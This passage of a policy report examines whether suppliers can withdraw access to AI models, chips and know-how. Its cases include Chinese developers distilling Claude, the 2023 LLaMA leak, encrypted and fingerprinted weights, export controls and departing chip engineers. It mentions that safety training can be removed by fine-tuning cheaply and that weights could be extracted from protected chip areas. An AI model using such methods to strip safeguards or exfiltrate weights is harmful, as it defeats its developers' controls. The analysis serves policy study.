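Developers that are blocked from distilling one company's models turn to another's. Z.AI first tried to distil Fable 5's cyber capabilities, but Anthropic says its safeguards made the results so poor that Z.AI gave up. Z.AI's staff then switched to the older Claude Opus 4.6 and another American company's best model, because they judged the safeguards there to be weaker. Constantin (2026) reports in *Moonshot reportedly turns to Google and Meta models for distillation* that Moonshot has begun distilling models from those two companies now that OpenAI's and Anthropic's are harder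 to copy. A single company's safeguards can therefore protect its own models but do much less to hold back the developers it has shut out, unless its competitors adopt similar ones.

Finding a replacement still takes time. A person familiar with Moonshot told Reuters that the safeguards had slowed its work. Z.AI missed its November release of GLM-5.5, and one of the two people who described the delay to Reuters blamed it partly on the safeguards.

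The safeguards may not have delayed Z.AI much. The Business Times reports that, before the new American rule on rented chips, the company had hoped to finish training GLM-5.5 and release it by the end of the year. That is a delay of about a month, only part of which would be due to the safeguards. Any further delay into 2027 would come from the rule. GLM-5.5 also has roughly 3 trillion weights, about four times as many as GLM-5.4, and an increase that large could easily delay a project by itself.

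Closing an account doesn't make the existing student model any less capable, but it can delay the next student model. This is some help to a supplier that only wants to stay ahead. If MiniMax could no longer reach new versions of Claude, it could use its saved answers to train its models only in what the old versions could do. Closing the account doesn't help a supplier worried about a particular dangerous skill once a student model has learned it, and several of these developers also publish their models' weights for anyone to download.

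### Lost answers or lost computing power?

Chinese developers lost much of their access to American models' reasoning in the autumn of 2026, shortly before the rule on rented chips took effect. If their next models are late or disappointing, both the access restrictions and the chip controls will get some of the credit. How much each contributed matters to governments, because the access restrictions depend mainly on AI companies and the chip controls on export officials.

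If developers that have kept their chips face delays before the February deadline for existing rentals, the cause is probably more the loss of answers than a lack of chips. A developer that had counted on renting extra chips in December would be an exception.

Moonshot and Z.AI also allow a rough comparison. Both used American models as teachers, but Moonshot trains on rented foreign chips, whereas Z.AI has started running part of its own data centre on Chinese chips, according to Constantin. If Moonshot falls much further behind than Z.AI after February, lost computing power is the likelier cause. If both slow down by about the same amount, the loss of the American models' answers becomes a more plausible cause. Two companies are a very small sample, though, and one of them might have a bad year. Moonshot is also looking for capacity in Europe, and Z.AI expects the rule to affect it too.

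Researchers could get a cleaner answer by training four copies of the same base model, with and without a teacher's answers, and with a full or reduced computing budget. Comparing copies with equal budgets would show the effect of losing the answers, and comparing copies with the same training examples would show the effect of losing computing power. The copy with no teacher and a reduced budget would show whether the two losses make each other worse. They probably do, because a developer without a teacher has to find good solutions by trial and error, which uses more computing power. DeepSeek's 2025 comparison is tentative evidence for this, but its two students had unequal budgets.

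The most direct evidence is in the companies' internal records, which would show whether chips sat idle while staff looked for training examples, or whether finished sets of examples went unused until chips were available.

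## Released model weights: from the LLaMA leak to revocable files

Several of the Chinese developers that Anthropic accuses of distilling Claude publish their own models' weights, which they cannot take back once others have downloaded them. In 2023 Meta gave the weights of its language model LLaMA only to researchers it had approved, but the weights leaked in about a week.

### The LLaMA leak

Meta announced LLaMA on 24 February 2023 in four sizes, from 7 billion to 65 billion weights. Meta's *Introducing LLaMA* (2023) presented it as a way for researchers without large computing facilities to study large language models. Universities, public bodies, civil society groups and industrial laboratories could apply for access, and Meta decided case by case. Successful applicants accepted a licence that banned commercial use, then downloaded the weights to their own machines.

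About a week later, a user of the forum 4chan posted a BitTorrent link to the files. BitTorrent users download pieces of a file from each other, so there is no central server to shut down. VICE's *Facebook’s Powerful Large Language Model Leaks Online* called this the first public leak of a major technology company's proprietary AI model. *Runaway LLaMA*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, reported that LLaMA had beaten OpenAI's older GPT-3 on all 20 tasks in one set of tests.

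*Democratising AI* (Seger, Ovadya and colleagues, 2023) calls the leak predictable, and arithmetic supports the claim. If 1,000 people had the files and each had a 1-in-500 chance of passing them on, the chance of at least one leak would be 1 − 0.998<sup>1000</sup>, or about 86 per cent.

Meta stood by its policy of sharing models with researchers and began sending takedown requests. On 20 March, Meta (2023) asked the code-sharing site GitHub to remove a repository called llama-dl, claiming copyright in the model. Meta said in the notice that most of the other users' copies of the repository infringed too, so GitHub applied the notice to all 403 repositories in the network. The takedown did not remove the model files from BitTorrent or from the computers of people who already had them.

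Meta's legal claim was also open to challenge. One GitHub user proposed answering that nobody can hold copyright in a neural network trained on public data.

In June, Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley, the leaders of the Senate Subcommittee on Privacy, Technology, and the Law (2023), complained to Meta that anyone in the world could now get the model "without monitoring or oversight". They asked how many researchers Meta had approved, and whether it had considered letting them use the model on Meta's own servers instead. Meta could have revoked that kind of hosted access.

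A copy of the smallest LLaMA model, uploaded by someone other than Meta, is still on the model-sharing site Hugging Face. According to its page, *llama-7b*, the copy is meant only for people whom Meta has approved and who have lost their own copy or had trouble converting it. Hugging Face counted 193,615 downloads in a month in early 2025 and 189,033 in a month in mid-2026. The number of people is probably much smaller, because automated systems can download the same file many times. The page also doesn't show that Meta tried and failed to remove this copy. Meta had little reason to remove it after publicly releasing the weights of a better model, Llama 2, later in 2023.

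### Why a file resists recall

The copy on Hugging Face has 6.74 billion weights. At two bytes each, they take up about 13.5 gigabytes, which takes 18 minutes to download at 100 megabits a second. Every copy works as well as the original, and none needs to contact Meta to run.

*On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor, Bommasani et al., 2024) lists the "inability to rescind model access" among the distinctive properties of models with widely available weights. A developer and the websites hosting its model can stop downloads from those sites, but they cannot revoke the copies people already have. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (Toh and Jain, 2026) makes the same argument about newer models. Once someone has downloaded a model, its developer can no longer monitor that copy, update its safeguards or retire it.

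Modified versions are even harder to find. A website can recognise an exact copy by computing a short fingerprint of the file, but changing a single weight changes the fingerprint. Users change weights for ordinary reasons, such as fine-tuning a model for a new task, merging it with another, or quantising it (storing each weight with fewer bits). Quantising the largest LLaMA from 16 bits to 4 would shrink it from 130 gigabytes to about 33.

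In early 2025 Hugging Face listed 590 adapters (small add-on files that alter a model's behaviour) for its copy of the smallest LLaMA, along with 17 fine-tuned and 3 quantised versions. The list includes only the versions whose origin Hugging Face knew. Toh and Jain point out that a model's origin becomes less clear each time someone modifies it and uploads the result.

Many users want weights because nobody can take them back. Kapoor and colleagues note that developers of closed models regularly retire them, which prevents scientists from repeating experiments. A hospital can also run a downloaded model without sending patient records to an outside company.

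Whether these benefits outweigh the danger depends on the model. Kapoor and colleagues found in 2024 that existing research was not enough to establish how much open models increased the risk of misuse compared with closed models or web search. A US government report that year also found too little evidence to justify restrictions. Models have become far more capable since then. Toh and Jain would still publish the weights of weaker models but would let only vetted organisations use the most capable ones, without downloading them.

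### What the developer can still withdraw

A developer that changes its mind after releasing a model can take several steps, but they affect an honest company much more than a hostile user:

| Step | Law-abiding company | Hostile user |
|---|---|---|
| End official downloads | Keeps its copy but cannot get another from the developer | Uses a saved copy or finds one on a file-sharing network |
| Terminate the licence | Has to delete the model and replace it in its products | Can ignore the termination |
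| Ask hosting companies to drop the model | Loses the service unless it has its own chips | Runs the model privately or under another name |
| Stop issuing updates | Keeps an ageing model without further fixes | Keeps the same ageing model |

The Llama 2 licence, as posted on Hugging Face, lets Meta terminate the agreement if a user breaches it, and the user must then "delete and cease use of" the model. A company with customers, auditors and assets to lose would probably comply. It might have to rebuild and retest software that depends on the model, as the Pentagon's contractors feared they would have to if they lost Claude.

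A criminal who uses the model to write fraudulent messages has no such reason to comply. Meta would first have to discover the breach and identify the user. It could then sue in California, whose courts have jurisdiction over disputes under the licence, but a judgment there would have little effect on someone hiding in another country. Kapoor and colleagues similarly describe restrictions on use as hard to enforce and easy for malicious users to ignore.

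Terminating a licence can therefore help a supplier hold back a commercial rival, since a company selling products in the United States cannot easily hide forever which model they use. It does little to contain a dangerous capability, because the people most likely to misuse that capability are also the most likely to keep the file.

Developers have somewhat more influence over models run by hosting companies. A service that specialises in running AI models knows which ones it offers, so Kapoor and colleagues think developers may be able to arrange some monitoring with it. A general cloud company may know only that a customer has rented some chips. Small models don't need a cloud company, and soon after the leak 4chan users claimed to be running LLaMA on their own machines.

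### Model weights in American export law

Nobody can recall published weights, so a government that wants to control them has to act before they spread. In January 2025, under the Biden administration, the US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) issued the *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), usually called the AI Diffusion Rule. It created a new export classification, 4E091, for the weights of the most advanced closed models. BIS reasoned that weights are the valuable part of a model, because other developers can often read about its design or work it out. It also thought that sending the weights abroad created some risk of theft, even when the recipient was a trustworthy company in an allied country.

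The category covered closed models trained with more than 10<sup>26</sup> operations, about 25 times as many as DeepSeek-R1. According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Artificial Intelligence Diffusion as Biden Exits* (2025), BIS would normally refuse a licence to export them, but it exempted most transfers to companies from 18 favoured places, including Britain, Japan and Taiwan. AGORA's *AI Diffusion Rule (US BIS)* (2025) also extends the control to weights that foreign developers produced with American-controlled chips, including fine-tuned and quantised versions.

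The rule required data centres that stored these weights abroad to keep them on dedicated devices and limit how fast data could leave through any connection to those devices. Any connection fast enough to extract the whole model in six months or less could offer only a narrow, carefully reviewed interface. For a model with a trillion two-byte weights, that speed is about 127 kilobytes a second. A data centre that broke the rule's security conditions could lose its approved status and be refused further chips, a penalty much like the one in the November 2026 rule on rented chips.

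Published weights were exempt from 4E091. ArentFox Schiff's *The Parting Blow* explains that the category also left out any closed model trained with fewer operations than the most advanced published one, so the threshold could rise as larger models were published. If a developer anywhere had published a model trained with 3 × 10<sup>26</sup> operations, American companies could have exported closed models trained with fewer operations without a licence under 4E091. This was sensible if the published model was about as good as the closed ones, because there would have been little left to protect. But it also meant that a foreign developer could undo much of the control by publishing one large model.

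Companies had until 15 May 2025 to comply. Two days before the deadline, the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce the rule. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) formally rescinded it in November 2026, and Morrison Foerster confirms that this removed 4E091. There is therefore no record of how well the control would have worked. BIS may still be able to restrict a particular model by letter, as it did with Fable 5 and Mythos 5, but a letter to the developer would come too late for weights already on BitTorrent.

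### Encrypted weights

Instead of trying to keep the file from spreading, a developer could release it in a form that nobody can use without permission. Cheng, Contente and colleagues (2024), in *OML*, describe one way to do this with a trusted execution environment, the protected area that many recent AI chips have:

1. The developer encrypts the weights so that only the protected area can decrypt them.
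2. The recipient's machine proves by remote attestation that it is running the approved software there.
3. For each request, the software checks whether the recipient has valid permission from the developer.
4. If so, it decrypts the weights inside the protected area, runs the model, and encrypts the weights again before leaving.

The recipient can make any number of copies of the encrypted file. To revoke access, the developer stops granting permission, and every copy becomes useless once the existing permissions run out.

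Cheng and colleagues rate this method as giving strong control for a moderate amount of extra computing. They thought it unsuitable for models with billions of weights because AI chips with protected areas were not commercially available, which is no longer true. Their other reservation still applies. The method works only if the chipmaker built the protected area correctly and the owner cannot work out its secrets from side effects such as timing or power use. An attacker who defeats the time-limited licence on one chip gains the use of that chip, but an attacker who extracts the decrypted weights from even one chip can run them on any suitable chip and publish them. Encrypted weights therefore need stronger protection than chip licences do, at least when the supplier wants to keep a dangerous capability from spreading.

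Fully homomorphic encryption would not rely on the chip. It lets a computer calculate with encrypted numbers without decrypting them, so the recipient could run the model but would need the developer to decrypt each answer. Its security rests on mathematical problems that researchers believe are very hard to solve. However, Cheng and colleagues estimate that it often takes 1,000 to 100,000 times as much computing. At that rate, an answer that normally takes ten seconds would take between about three hours and twelve days.

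### A new permission for each answer

Cheng and colleagues use the name OML (open-access, monetizable and loyal) for any model that people can download and run themselves but that works properly only with the owner's permission for each use. Suppose the original model *M* gives the answer *M*(*x*) to a question *x*. The user sends the owner a short code computed from *x*, and the owner uses a secret key to turn this code into a permission *p*<sub>x</sub> that is valid only for that question. The released model then has to meet two conditions:

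*d*(*M*<sub>OML</sub>(*x*, *p*<sub>x</sub>), *M*(*x*)) ≤ ε<sub>utility</sub>

*d*(*M*<sub>OML</sub>(*x*, *p*), *M*(*x*)) > ε<sub>robust</sub> for any invalid *p*

Here *d* measures how far apart two answers are, and ε<sub>robust</sub> is larger than ε<sub>utility</sub>. The answer is close to the original model's with the right permission and noticeably worse with a wrong one.

If a program simply checks the permission and then runs the model, the user can delete the check because they have the whole program. The owner has to build the check into the model's calculations so thoroughly that removing it would be about as hard as training a new model. Developers can scramble the program today with almost no loss of speed, but they cannot prove that a skilled attacker won't unscramble it. Cheng and colleagues prove that an ideal form of scrambling, called indistinguishability obfuscation, would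 be enough, but nobody can yet apply it to a large language model.

Even ideal scrambling would have limits. Cheng and colleagues prove that no such scheme can be perfectly secure against an attacker with unlimited computing power and unlimited authorised answers. They also show that, under certain assumptions, an attacker can train a close imitation of the model from a number of authorised answers proportional to

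(*D* + ln(1/δ)) / ε²

where *D* measures the model's complexity, ε is the error the attacker will accept, and δ is the chance that the attempt fails. Accepting half the error takes about four times as many answers. This is distillation again, so the owner has to limit how many permissions it grants. The formula is for imitating the whole model on typical questions, and copying one skill may take far fewer answers, as it did for the Shanghai researchers who distilled OpenAI's o1.

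OML 1.0, the version Cheng and colleagues have tested, aims to catch unauthorised use afterwards rather than block it. The owner trains the model to give secret responses to secret questions, which act as fingerprints. Companies that host the model put down a deposit and promise to report every use. Inspectors posing as ordinary customers send them some of the secret questions. A company loses its deposit if its model gives the secret response and the company has not reported that use.

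If a company fails to report a share α of its traffic, *n* such questions will detect the omission with probability 1 − (1 − α)<sup>n</sup>. With fifty questions, the probability is 99.5 per cent if the company hides 10 per cent of its traffic, but only about 39 per cent if it hides 1 per cent.

In tests, a model with about 7 billion weights could hold roughly 1,000 fingerprints with almost no loss of accuracy. With up to 2,000 fingerprints, at least about half survived ordinary fine-tuning. If half of the 50 fingerprints in the example had disappeared, the inspectors would still have about a 93 per cent chance of catching the company that hides 10 per cent of its traffic. These results are encouraging for collecting fees from commercial hosts, but they are little guide to whether fingerprints would survive a user's deliberate attempts to remove them. The method also cannot catch an army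 that runs the model on a closed network, because inspectors cannot send the model questions.

### Training that resists modification

Developers could also accept that a released model will stay in circulation and try to make its safeguards permanent. One approach is to simulate an attacker during training. The developer repeatedly fine-tunes a copy of the model to make it answer dangerous requests, measures how well this works, and adjusts the original weights so that the next attempt works less well. Ideally, removing the safeguards would take as much work as training a new model.

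Ordinary safety training falls far short of this standard. Toh and Jain cite a study in which researchers undid it in the 70-billion-weight chat version of Llama 2 with less than $200 of computing. Another team needed only about 100 examples. Fine-tuning on harmless data can also weaken safeguards, so a company might damage them by accident while adapting a model to its own work. Toh and Jain therefore doubt that a safety test of the original model is much of a guide to the versions other people make from it. Before deciding who may have the weights, they would test whether the safeguards survive deliberate attempts to remove them.

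Passing such a test would show only that a model resisted the methods and budgets the testers tried. Attackers can try others, on as many copies and for as long as they like, and the developer cannot strengthen a copy it has already released. Honest users, who are attracted to released weights because they can adapt them, might also lose some of that freedom.

Resistant training would not revoke access, since a recipient that broke its agreement would still have a working model. It could help a supplier cap the danger users pose, if the safeguards held. Customers who can fine-tune a hosted model may also be able to remove its safeguards, as researchers have done with a closed model. But the company hosting the model can detect the attempt, close the account and delete the altered version.

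## Know-how: American engineers leave Chinese chip plants

Anyone can run a model once its weights are released, but training its successor takes skilled people. In October 2022 the United States tried to withdraw skilled people from China's chip industry by restricting Americans from helping Chinese plants make advanced chips. The American engineers left within days, but the plants kept their machines and whatever the engineers had taught their Chinese colleagues.

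### A control on people

American export controls mostly cover goods, software and technical information, but the Bureau of Industry and Security (2022) extended them to the work people and companies do. Since 12 October 2022, a "U.S. person" has needed a licence to support the development or production of advanced chips in China, even if American export law doesn't cover the equipment involved. The term covers American companies, citizens and green-card holders. Support includes shipping equipment, arranging for someone else to ship it, and servicing it. NAND flash chips, the memory in phones and solid-state drives, count as advanced under the rule if they have 128 or more layers of memory cells.

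Older rules generally applied only when Americans knew they were contributing to a weapons programme. BIS argued that China's policy of merging civilian and military industry made this hard to know. It would normally refuse a licence, but would judge applications case by case for plants whose owners had headquarters in the United States or certain friendly countries. BIS expected the main part of this control to produce only five extra applications a year, so it probably assumed that most companies would stop the work.

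The American equipment makers Applied Materials, Lam Research and KLA began withdrawing engineers from Chinese chip plants the day the rule took effect, according to Han and Ke's *Major US fab toolmakers withdrawing staff from China plants*. Bloomberg's *US Chip Suppliers Pull Back From China's Yangtze Memory After Biden Ban* reported that one of the plants belonged to Yangtze Memory Technologies (YMTC), China's most advanced maker of memory chips. The Dutch company ASML also kept its American staff away from Chinese customers (Pan, Cao and Qu, *Tech war*).

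Suppliers' engineers install machines in a chip plant, keep them calibrated and trace faults. KLA and Lam withdrew dozens of these engineers from YMTC and paused upgrades to its machines, according to SupplyChainBrain's *U.S. Suppliers Halt Operations at Top Chinese Memory Chip Maker*. RSIS (2022), a research institute in Singapore, noted that suppliers also planned to withdraw research staff who worked inside Chinese companies. According to S&P Global, Applied Materials estimated that the new regulations would reduce its sales that quarter by about $400 million, or 6 per cent. That figure includes sales of equipment it could no longer ship, so it does not measure the value of the engineers' work.

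The rule also affected the Chinese companies' own employees. American staff at YMTC, the memory maker CXMT and other companies resigned one after another, according to the trade publication Evertiq. Many senior managers and engineers in the Chinese industry were born in China but held American citizenship or green cards, so they had to choose between their jobs and their legal status in the United States. Those who gave up a green card could keep working, and the United States could not take back what they knew.

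### YMTC four years later

The reports from October 2022 describe paused upgrades and suspended services, but not idle plants. The United States added YMTC to its trade blacklist that December, so the engineers' departure cannot be the only reason the company later had trouble getting equipment.

By the second quarter of 2026 YMTC was the world's third-largest supplier of NAND by volume, ahead of Japan's Kioxia and America's Micron. Kwon (2026), in *中 YMTC, IPO로 삼성·SK 추격 가속…낸드 출하량 세계 3위*, puts its share that quarter at 16.5 per cent, while Hwang (2026), in *CXMT 이어 中 YMTC도 IPO 본격화⋯6.8조원 조달 추진*, puts it at 14 per cent. Both cite the research firm Counterpoint and rank YMTC third. It was only fifth by revenue because it sells fewer of the expensive products that businesses buy.

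YMTC makes the memory cells and the circuits that control them on separate wafers (discs of silicon), then bonds the wafers together. According to Kwon, this has helped it add layers with the equipment it already had. Its engineers therefore improved the product while the suppliers were away, as well as keeping the American machines running.

The company's profits are a poor measure of this progress. In the first quarter of 2026 its parent made a profit of 33.4 billion yuan (about $5 billion), more than in all previous years combined, according to DIGITIMES's *YMTC's high-profile IPO masks three long-term hurdles* (2026). But YMTC's average selling price was 173 per cent above its 2025 average, mainly because AI data centres needed storage. At 2025 prices, the parent's revenue of 47 billion yuan would have been about 17 billion, against a quarterly average of just under 16 billion that year.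 The volume of chips sold had therefore risen by perhaps a tenth, and most of the remaining revenue growth came from the storage shortage.

YMTC's production lines are now running near full capacity. Its parent has applied to raise 33 billion yuan on the Shanghai stock exchange and would spend 20.8 billion of it on upgrading those lines. YMTC wants to be the largest NAND supplier by the end of 2027, according to Wang (2026), in *YMTC targets global NAND lead by 2027*. CXMT, which makes the other main type of memory chip, listed its shares in July 2026.

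YMTC might have grown even faster with its suppliers' help, and memory is only one part of the industry. People involved in China's chip programme told Reuters that export restrictions had slowed the country's progress for years and limited Huawei's production of advanced chips. But YMTC could clearly still run and improve its plants after the withdrawal.

### Former ASML engineers in Shenzhen

China has also recruited people who learned their skills at foreign suppliers. Reuters' *Inside China's 'Manhattan Project' to rival Western chip power* (2025) reports that a team of former ASML engineers completed a prototype extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography machine in a Shenzhen laboratory in early 2025. EUV machines use very short-wavelength light to print the smallest circuits on chips. Only ASML sells them, and it says it has never sold one to a customer in China.

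The recruits included recently retired engineers born in China. One received an identity card in a false name and then recognised former colleagues who were also using aliases. China's wider campaign to recruit chip experts from abroad offered signing bonuses starting at 3 million to 5 million yuan ($420,000 to $700,000). Two people with knowledge of the project said that copying the machine would have been nearly impossible without the ASML veterans.

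The laboratory is also trying to spread their skills. About 100 recent graduates take apart and reassemble components while a camera above each desk records the work. Those who succeed receive a bonus. The recordings may preserve steps that nobody would think to write down, and the graduates get practice they couldn't get from a manual.

In December 2025 the prototype was producing EUV light but had not made a working chip. The team had struggled to match the optics that the German company Zeiss makes for ASML. It used parts from older ASML machines, bought secondhand, and restricted components from Japan. The government wanted working chips by 2028, but people close to the project thought 2030 was more realistic. ASML took 18 years to get from its first prototype in 2001 to commercial chips.

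Most of this account comes from anonymous sources, and a prototype that makes light is still far from a dependable production machine. But the account does show why it is difficult to control where people take their knowledge. The American rule does not cover a Chinese citizen who has left a Dutch company, and ASML says it cannot restrict where former employees work. Confidentiality agreements are hard to enforce abroad. In 2019, ASML won an $845 million judgment against a former engineer it accused of stealing trade secrets, but he declared bankruptcy and still operates in Beijing.

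### Could a country forget how to build a bomb?

People close to the Shenzhen project compare it to the Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs. *Tacit Knowledge, Weapons Design, and the Uninvention of Nuclear Weapons*, by the sociologists MacKenzie and Spinardi (1995), uses the original project to argue that know-how can disappear. According to the paper, weapons designers rely on tacit, or unwritten, judgement that they pass on by working together. If all design stopped for about two generations, the last experienced designers would die without successors, and a later team would have to reinvent much of the work, even with the old drawings.

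MacKenzie (1996) reprints the article in *Knowing Machines*, including its evidence from Los Alamos. The first plan for the laboratory, in 1942, provided for 38 scientists and assistants, because physicists thought a bomb would be easy to design once they had the nuclear material. Less than three years later, the laboratory had about 3,000 technical staff. Much of their work was practical, such as casting explosives without cracks or bubbles and setting them off at exactly the same moment.

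MacKenzie and Spinardi also interviewed nearly 50 current and former staff of nuclear weapons laboratories. The designers said that a newcomer needed five years to become useful and perhaps ten to be fully trained. One had tried to put everything into a secret textbook and failed because the knowledge was "too dynamic". Some designers opposed a ban on nuclear tests and so had a reason to stress the need for experience. But neither the colleagues who supported a ban nor the laboratories' computer specialists denied the role of tacit knowledge.

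Countries that tried to copy the American bomb also had trouble. The Soviet Union had a detailed description of it from the spy Klaus Fuchs, and Britain had scientists who had worked at Los Alamos, yet both took longer than the Americans:

| Country | From start of programme to first atomic test | From atomic to hydrogen bomb test | Help with the first design |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 3 years | 7 years | None |
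| Soviet Union | 4 years | 4 years | Fuchs's description |
| Britain | 5 years | 5 years | Los Alamos veterans |
| France | 5 years | 8 years | None known |
| China | About 9 years | 3 years | Shredded but legible Soviet papers |

British scientists had hoped to reproduce the American design from memory, but they changed it twice and filled gaps between the explosive charges with adhesive tape. These delays are only rough evidence of missing skill, because each country also had to produce its own plutonium or enriched uranium, and Britain had fewer resources than the United States.

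The main objection to the argument is that a second builder has advantages the first one lacked. It knows that the technology can be built, and it can often buy better tools. The table somewhat supports this, since three of the four later countries moved from an atomic to a hydrogen bomb faster than the United States had. Jeff Koch, a former ASML engineer, made the same point about EUV, telling Reuters that because commercial machines exist, China's engineers "aren't starting from zero".

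MacKenzie and Spinardi accept much of this objection. They add that builders can learn related skills in the nuclear power industry or from work on conventional explosives. In a newspaper article, *Isn't it time we forgot about the atomic bomb?*, they also concede that people willing to take short cuts might build a crude device reasonably quickly. On tools, they reply that Iraq bought furnaces, presses and high-speed cameras but still had no finished bomb design in 1991, partly because it lacked skilled staff. Iraq also lacked nuclear material, so its failure is not conclusive evidence.

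The evidence that weapons-design skill fades without practice is weaker than the evidence that it matters. No country with a full nuclear weapons programme has stopped for two generations and then tried to restart it. The closest case in the article is a three-year pause in American testing that began in 1958. Some senior designers left, and younger ones came to trust their computer programs too much. A later test showed that they had badly underestimated how much ageing affected their weapons. But the designers may never have understood this effect, in which case the pause hid their ignorance rather than causing them to forget.

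### Learning to train a large model

AI developers have written down much of what they know. DeepSeek published the weights of its R1 model and an account of its training methods, and other Chinese companies have done much the same. Leading American developers disclose less. OpenAI's 2023 technical report on GPT-4, for example, left out the model's size, hardware, training data and training method.

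Some problems appear only in very large training runs. In 2022 Google reported that while it was training PaLM, a model with 540 billion weights, the loss (the model's prediction error) suddenly jumped on about 20 occasions, which had not happened with smaller versions. After each jump, Google's engineers returned to a saved copy from about 100 steps earlier and skipped the next few hundred batches of data. This worked, but they left a more principled solution to later research.

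Hardware also fails often at this scale. Meta's 2024 paper on Llama 3 reports 419 unexpected interruptions during 54 days of training on about 16,000 chips, or about one every three hours, mostly due to faulty hardware. A team needs software that detects a failed chip and restarts the job quickly, and it can't fully test this software without thousands of chips.

Papers like these make the next team's work easier by turning one company's experience into written instructions. DeepSeek reported in December 2024 that it had trained its V3 model on about 2,000 Nvidia chips without having to return to an earlier saved copy of the model. The company had clearly learned to manage a large run, whether from papers, its own earlier models or people it had hired.

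### People and AI assistants

Staff take the unpublished part of this knowledge with them when they change jobs, as former OpenAI employees did when they founded Anthropic. Skills also cross borders, but China does not depend entirely on people returning from the United States. A 2025 study by Stanford University's Hoover Institution of the careers of about 200 researchers credited on DeepSeek's papers found that more than half had studied and worked only in China, while about a quarter had spent time at an American institution. A rule like the one of October 2022 would therefore have little effect on a company like DeepSeek, because most of its researchers are neither American nor employed by an American supplier.

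AI models can now write training code, run experiments and look for the cause of a fault, so a small team can attempt more than its own experience would allow. A supplier can cut off access to a hosted model but not to a downloaded one. Several Chinese developers concentrated on coding and tool use when they distilled Claude, so their own models have probably gained some of these skills.

An assistant may still lack some of what an experienced engineer knows. It can draw on published papers, but not on a company's unpublished failures unless someone gives it the records. It could make up for some of this by running many small experiments, though problems like PaLM's may not show up in them. The experiments and the assistant both need computing power, so AI assistance makes a developer less dependent on particular people but more dependent on chips.

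### Skill without chips

A supplier can stop teaching by recalling its engineers, but it cannot withdraw what people have already learned. Iran's experience with centrifuges and YMTC's with American machines both support this. YMTC's case does not show whether skills fade without practice, because its plants kept running and its staff practised every day.

Know-how may fade faster in AI if a developer loses its computing power, because its engineers could no longer practise large training runs. This is plausible, but there is almost no direct evidence. Even after the February 2027 deadline for existing rentals, Chinese developers will have domestic chips and can still rent smaller numbers of American ones. Their engineers would lose practice mainly with the largest runs, and would still have their code and their records of earlier runs.

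A developer short of chips might lose its know-how sooner because engineers leave than because they forget. Engineers who want to train large models have good reason to move to a company with enough chips to do it. That would weaken their old employer, but their country would keep their know-how if they moved to a domestic rival. Those who stayed could also fall behind as methods changed, which would help a supplier that wants to keep its lead. But a government worried about one dangerous capability should not count on engineers forgetting how to build it. In *Irreversibility and Nuclear Disarmament*, Ritchie (2023) treats the erosion of tacit knowledge as only one part of making disarmament last, alongside dismantling the materials and institutions that a weapons programme needs.

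## What the cases have in common and where they differ

The Chinese chip plants that lost their American engineers, and the recipients in most of the other cases, kept something that stayed useful long after the supplier acted.

| Case | Access withdrawn | Time to take effect | What the recipient kept | How long that stayed useful | Possible replacements | What bystanders lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
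| Iran, 2025 | Relief from UN sanctions | 30 days from notification | Centrifuges, enriched uranium, skills | Over a year so far, despite bombing | Trade with China and Russia | Inspections Iran had just agreed to resume |
| India, from 1974 | Reactor parts, expertise, fuel | Days for Canadian shipments, years for Tarapur's fuel | CIRUS, its plutonium, reactor designs | 36 years for CIRUS | France, the Soviet Union, Indian industry | Electricity around Tarapur |
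| Russia, 2022 | Aircraft leases, parts, maintenance | About a month for leases, years for maintenance | Most of the aircraft | Over four years so far | Parts dealers in other countries | Insurers' money |
| Claude, 2026 | Fable 5 and Mythos 5; separately, Claude at the Pentagon | Hours; over six months at the Pentagon | Answers, code, older models | Until needs or software change | Rival American developers | 19 days of Fable 5; contractors' business |
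| Rented chips, 2026 | New chips for data centres with large Chinese customers | Up to 90 days for existing rentals | Trained weights, experience | Not yet known | Chinese chips, smaller rentals | Data-centre owners' customers and financing |
| Chips already sold | None yet; the Chip Security Act would only locate chips | Perhaps December 2027 for basic checks | The chips | About four years for leading work, longer for the rest | Smuggled or Chinese chips | Nothing yet |
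| Distillation, 2026 | Accounts, then the full reasoning | At once, but developers opened new accounts | Saved answers, trained models | Indefinitely for a skill already learned | Other American models | Honest users' view of the reasoning |
| LLaMA, 2023 | A GitHub repository and its copies | Weeks after the leak | Every copy of the weights | Over three years so far | Other people's copies | Some GitHub users' repositories |
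| Chip engineers, 2022 | American staff and services | Days | Machines, skills | Over four years so far | Chinese staff, foreign recruits | Jobs or US residency, for some employees |

Running the servers gave Anthropic far more control over Fable 5 than legal ownership gave the lessors over their aircraft. A halt in supply hit Fable 5's users and the Tarapur power station hardest, because the users relied on a regular supply of answers and the station on regular deliveries of uranium. The nine cases can't show how often revocation works, particularly since four of the six AI cases involve American pressure on Chinese companies.

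Recipients also differed in how easily they could replace the supplier. *Economic Power in International Trade* (2026) credits the economist Albert Hirschman with the idea that a country's dependence on a trading partner is determined by how well it could find substitutes if the trade stopped. *Artificial Intelligence as an Economic, Environmental, Geopolitical, and Social Transformation* (2026) lists four obstacles to substitution in AI: small inventories, high switching costs, slow approval of new suppliers, and the time needed to build new capacity. The Pentagon had rival models available but needed more than six months to get them approved and installed. Chinese chipmakers need new factories, which take much longer.

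Bystanders lost most when the supplier could not single out the users it wanted to exclude, as Anthropic found with both foreigners and distillers.

### A model that stops improving

The value of a kept model depends partly on how fast other models improve. Epoch AI, a research organisation, combines the results of many tests into one score, the Epoch Capabilities Index. The best score has risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024, when the first models trained to reason at length appeared.

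Suppose the best model scores 174 on the day of revocation and the recipient's copy of another model scores 170. A year later, the copy can still do everything it did before and still scores 170, but the best model now scores 188, so the gap has grown from 4 points to 18. An 18-point gap is about the difference between Gemini 2.5 Pro, Google's leading model of March 2025, and Claude Fable 5, which came out 15 months later.

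LLaMA fell further behind newer models although its leaked files did not change. Epoch gives its largest version a score of about 110, 16 points below GPT-4, which OpenAI released less than three weeks after LLaMA. By June 2026, LLaMA was 53 points below Fable 5.

The gap in the illustration depends heavily on the pace of progress:

| Frontier's pace | Gap after one year | Gap after two years | Time until downloadable models overtake the copy |
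|---|---|---|---|
| 6 points a year (the rate for models without long reasoning) | 10 points | 16 points | 8 months |
| 14 points a year (the current trend) | 18 points | 32 points | 3.4 months |
| 28 points a year (if the pace doubled) | 32 points | 60 points | 1.7 months |

An earlier estimate by Epoch AI of about 15 points a year would hardly change the middle row.

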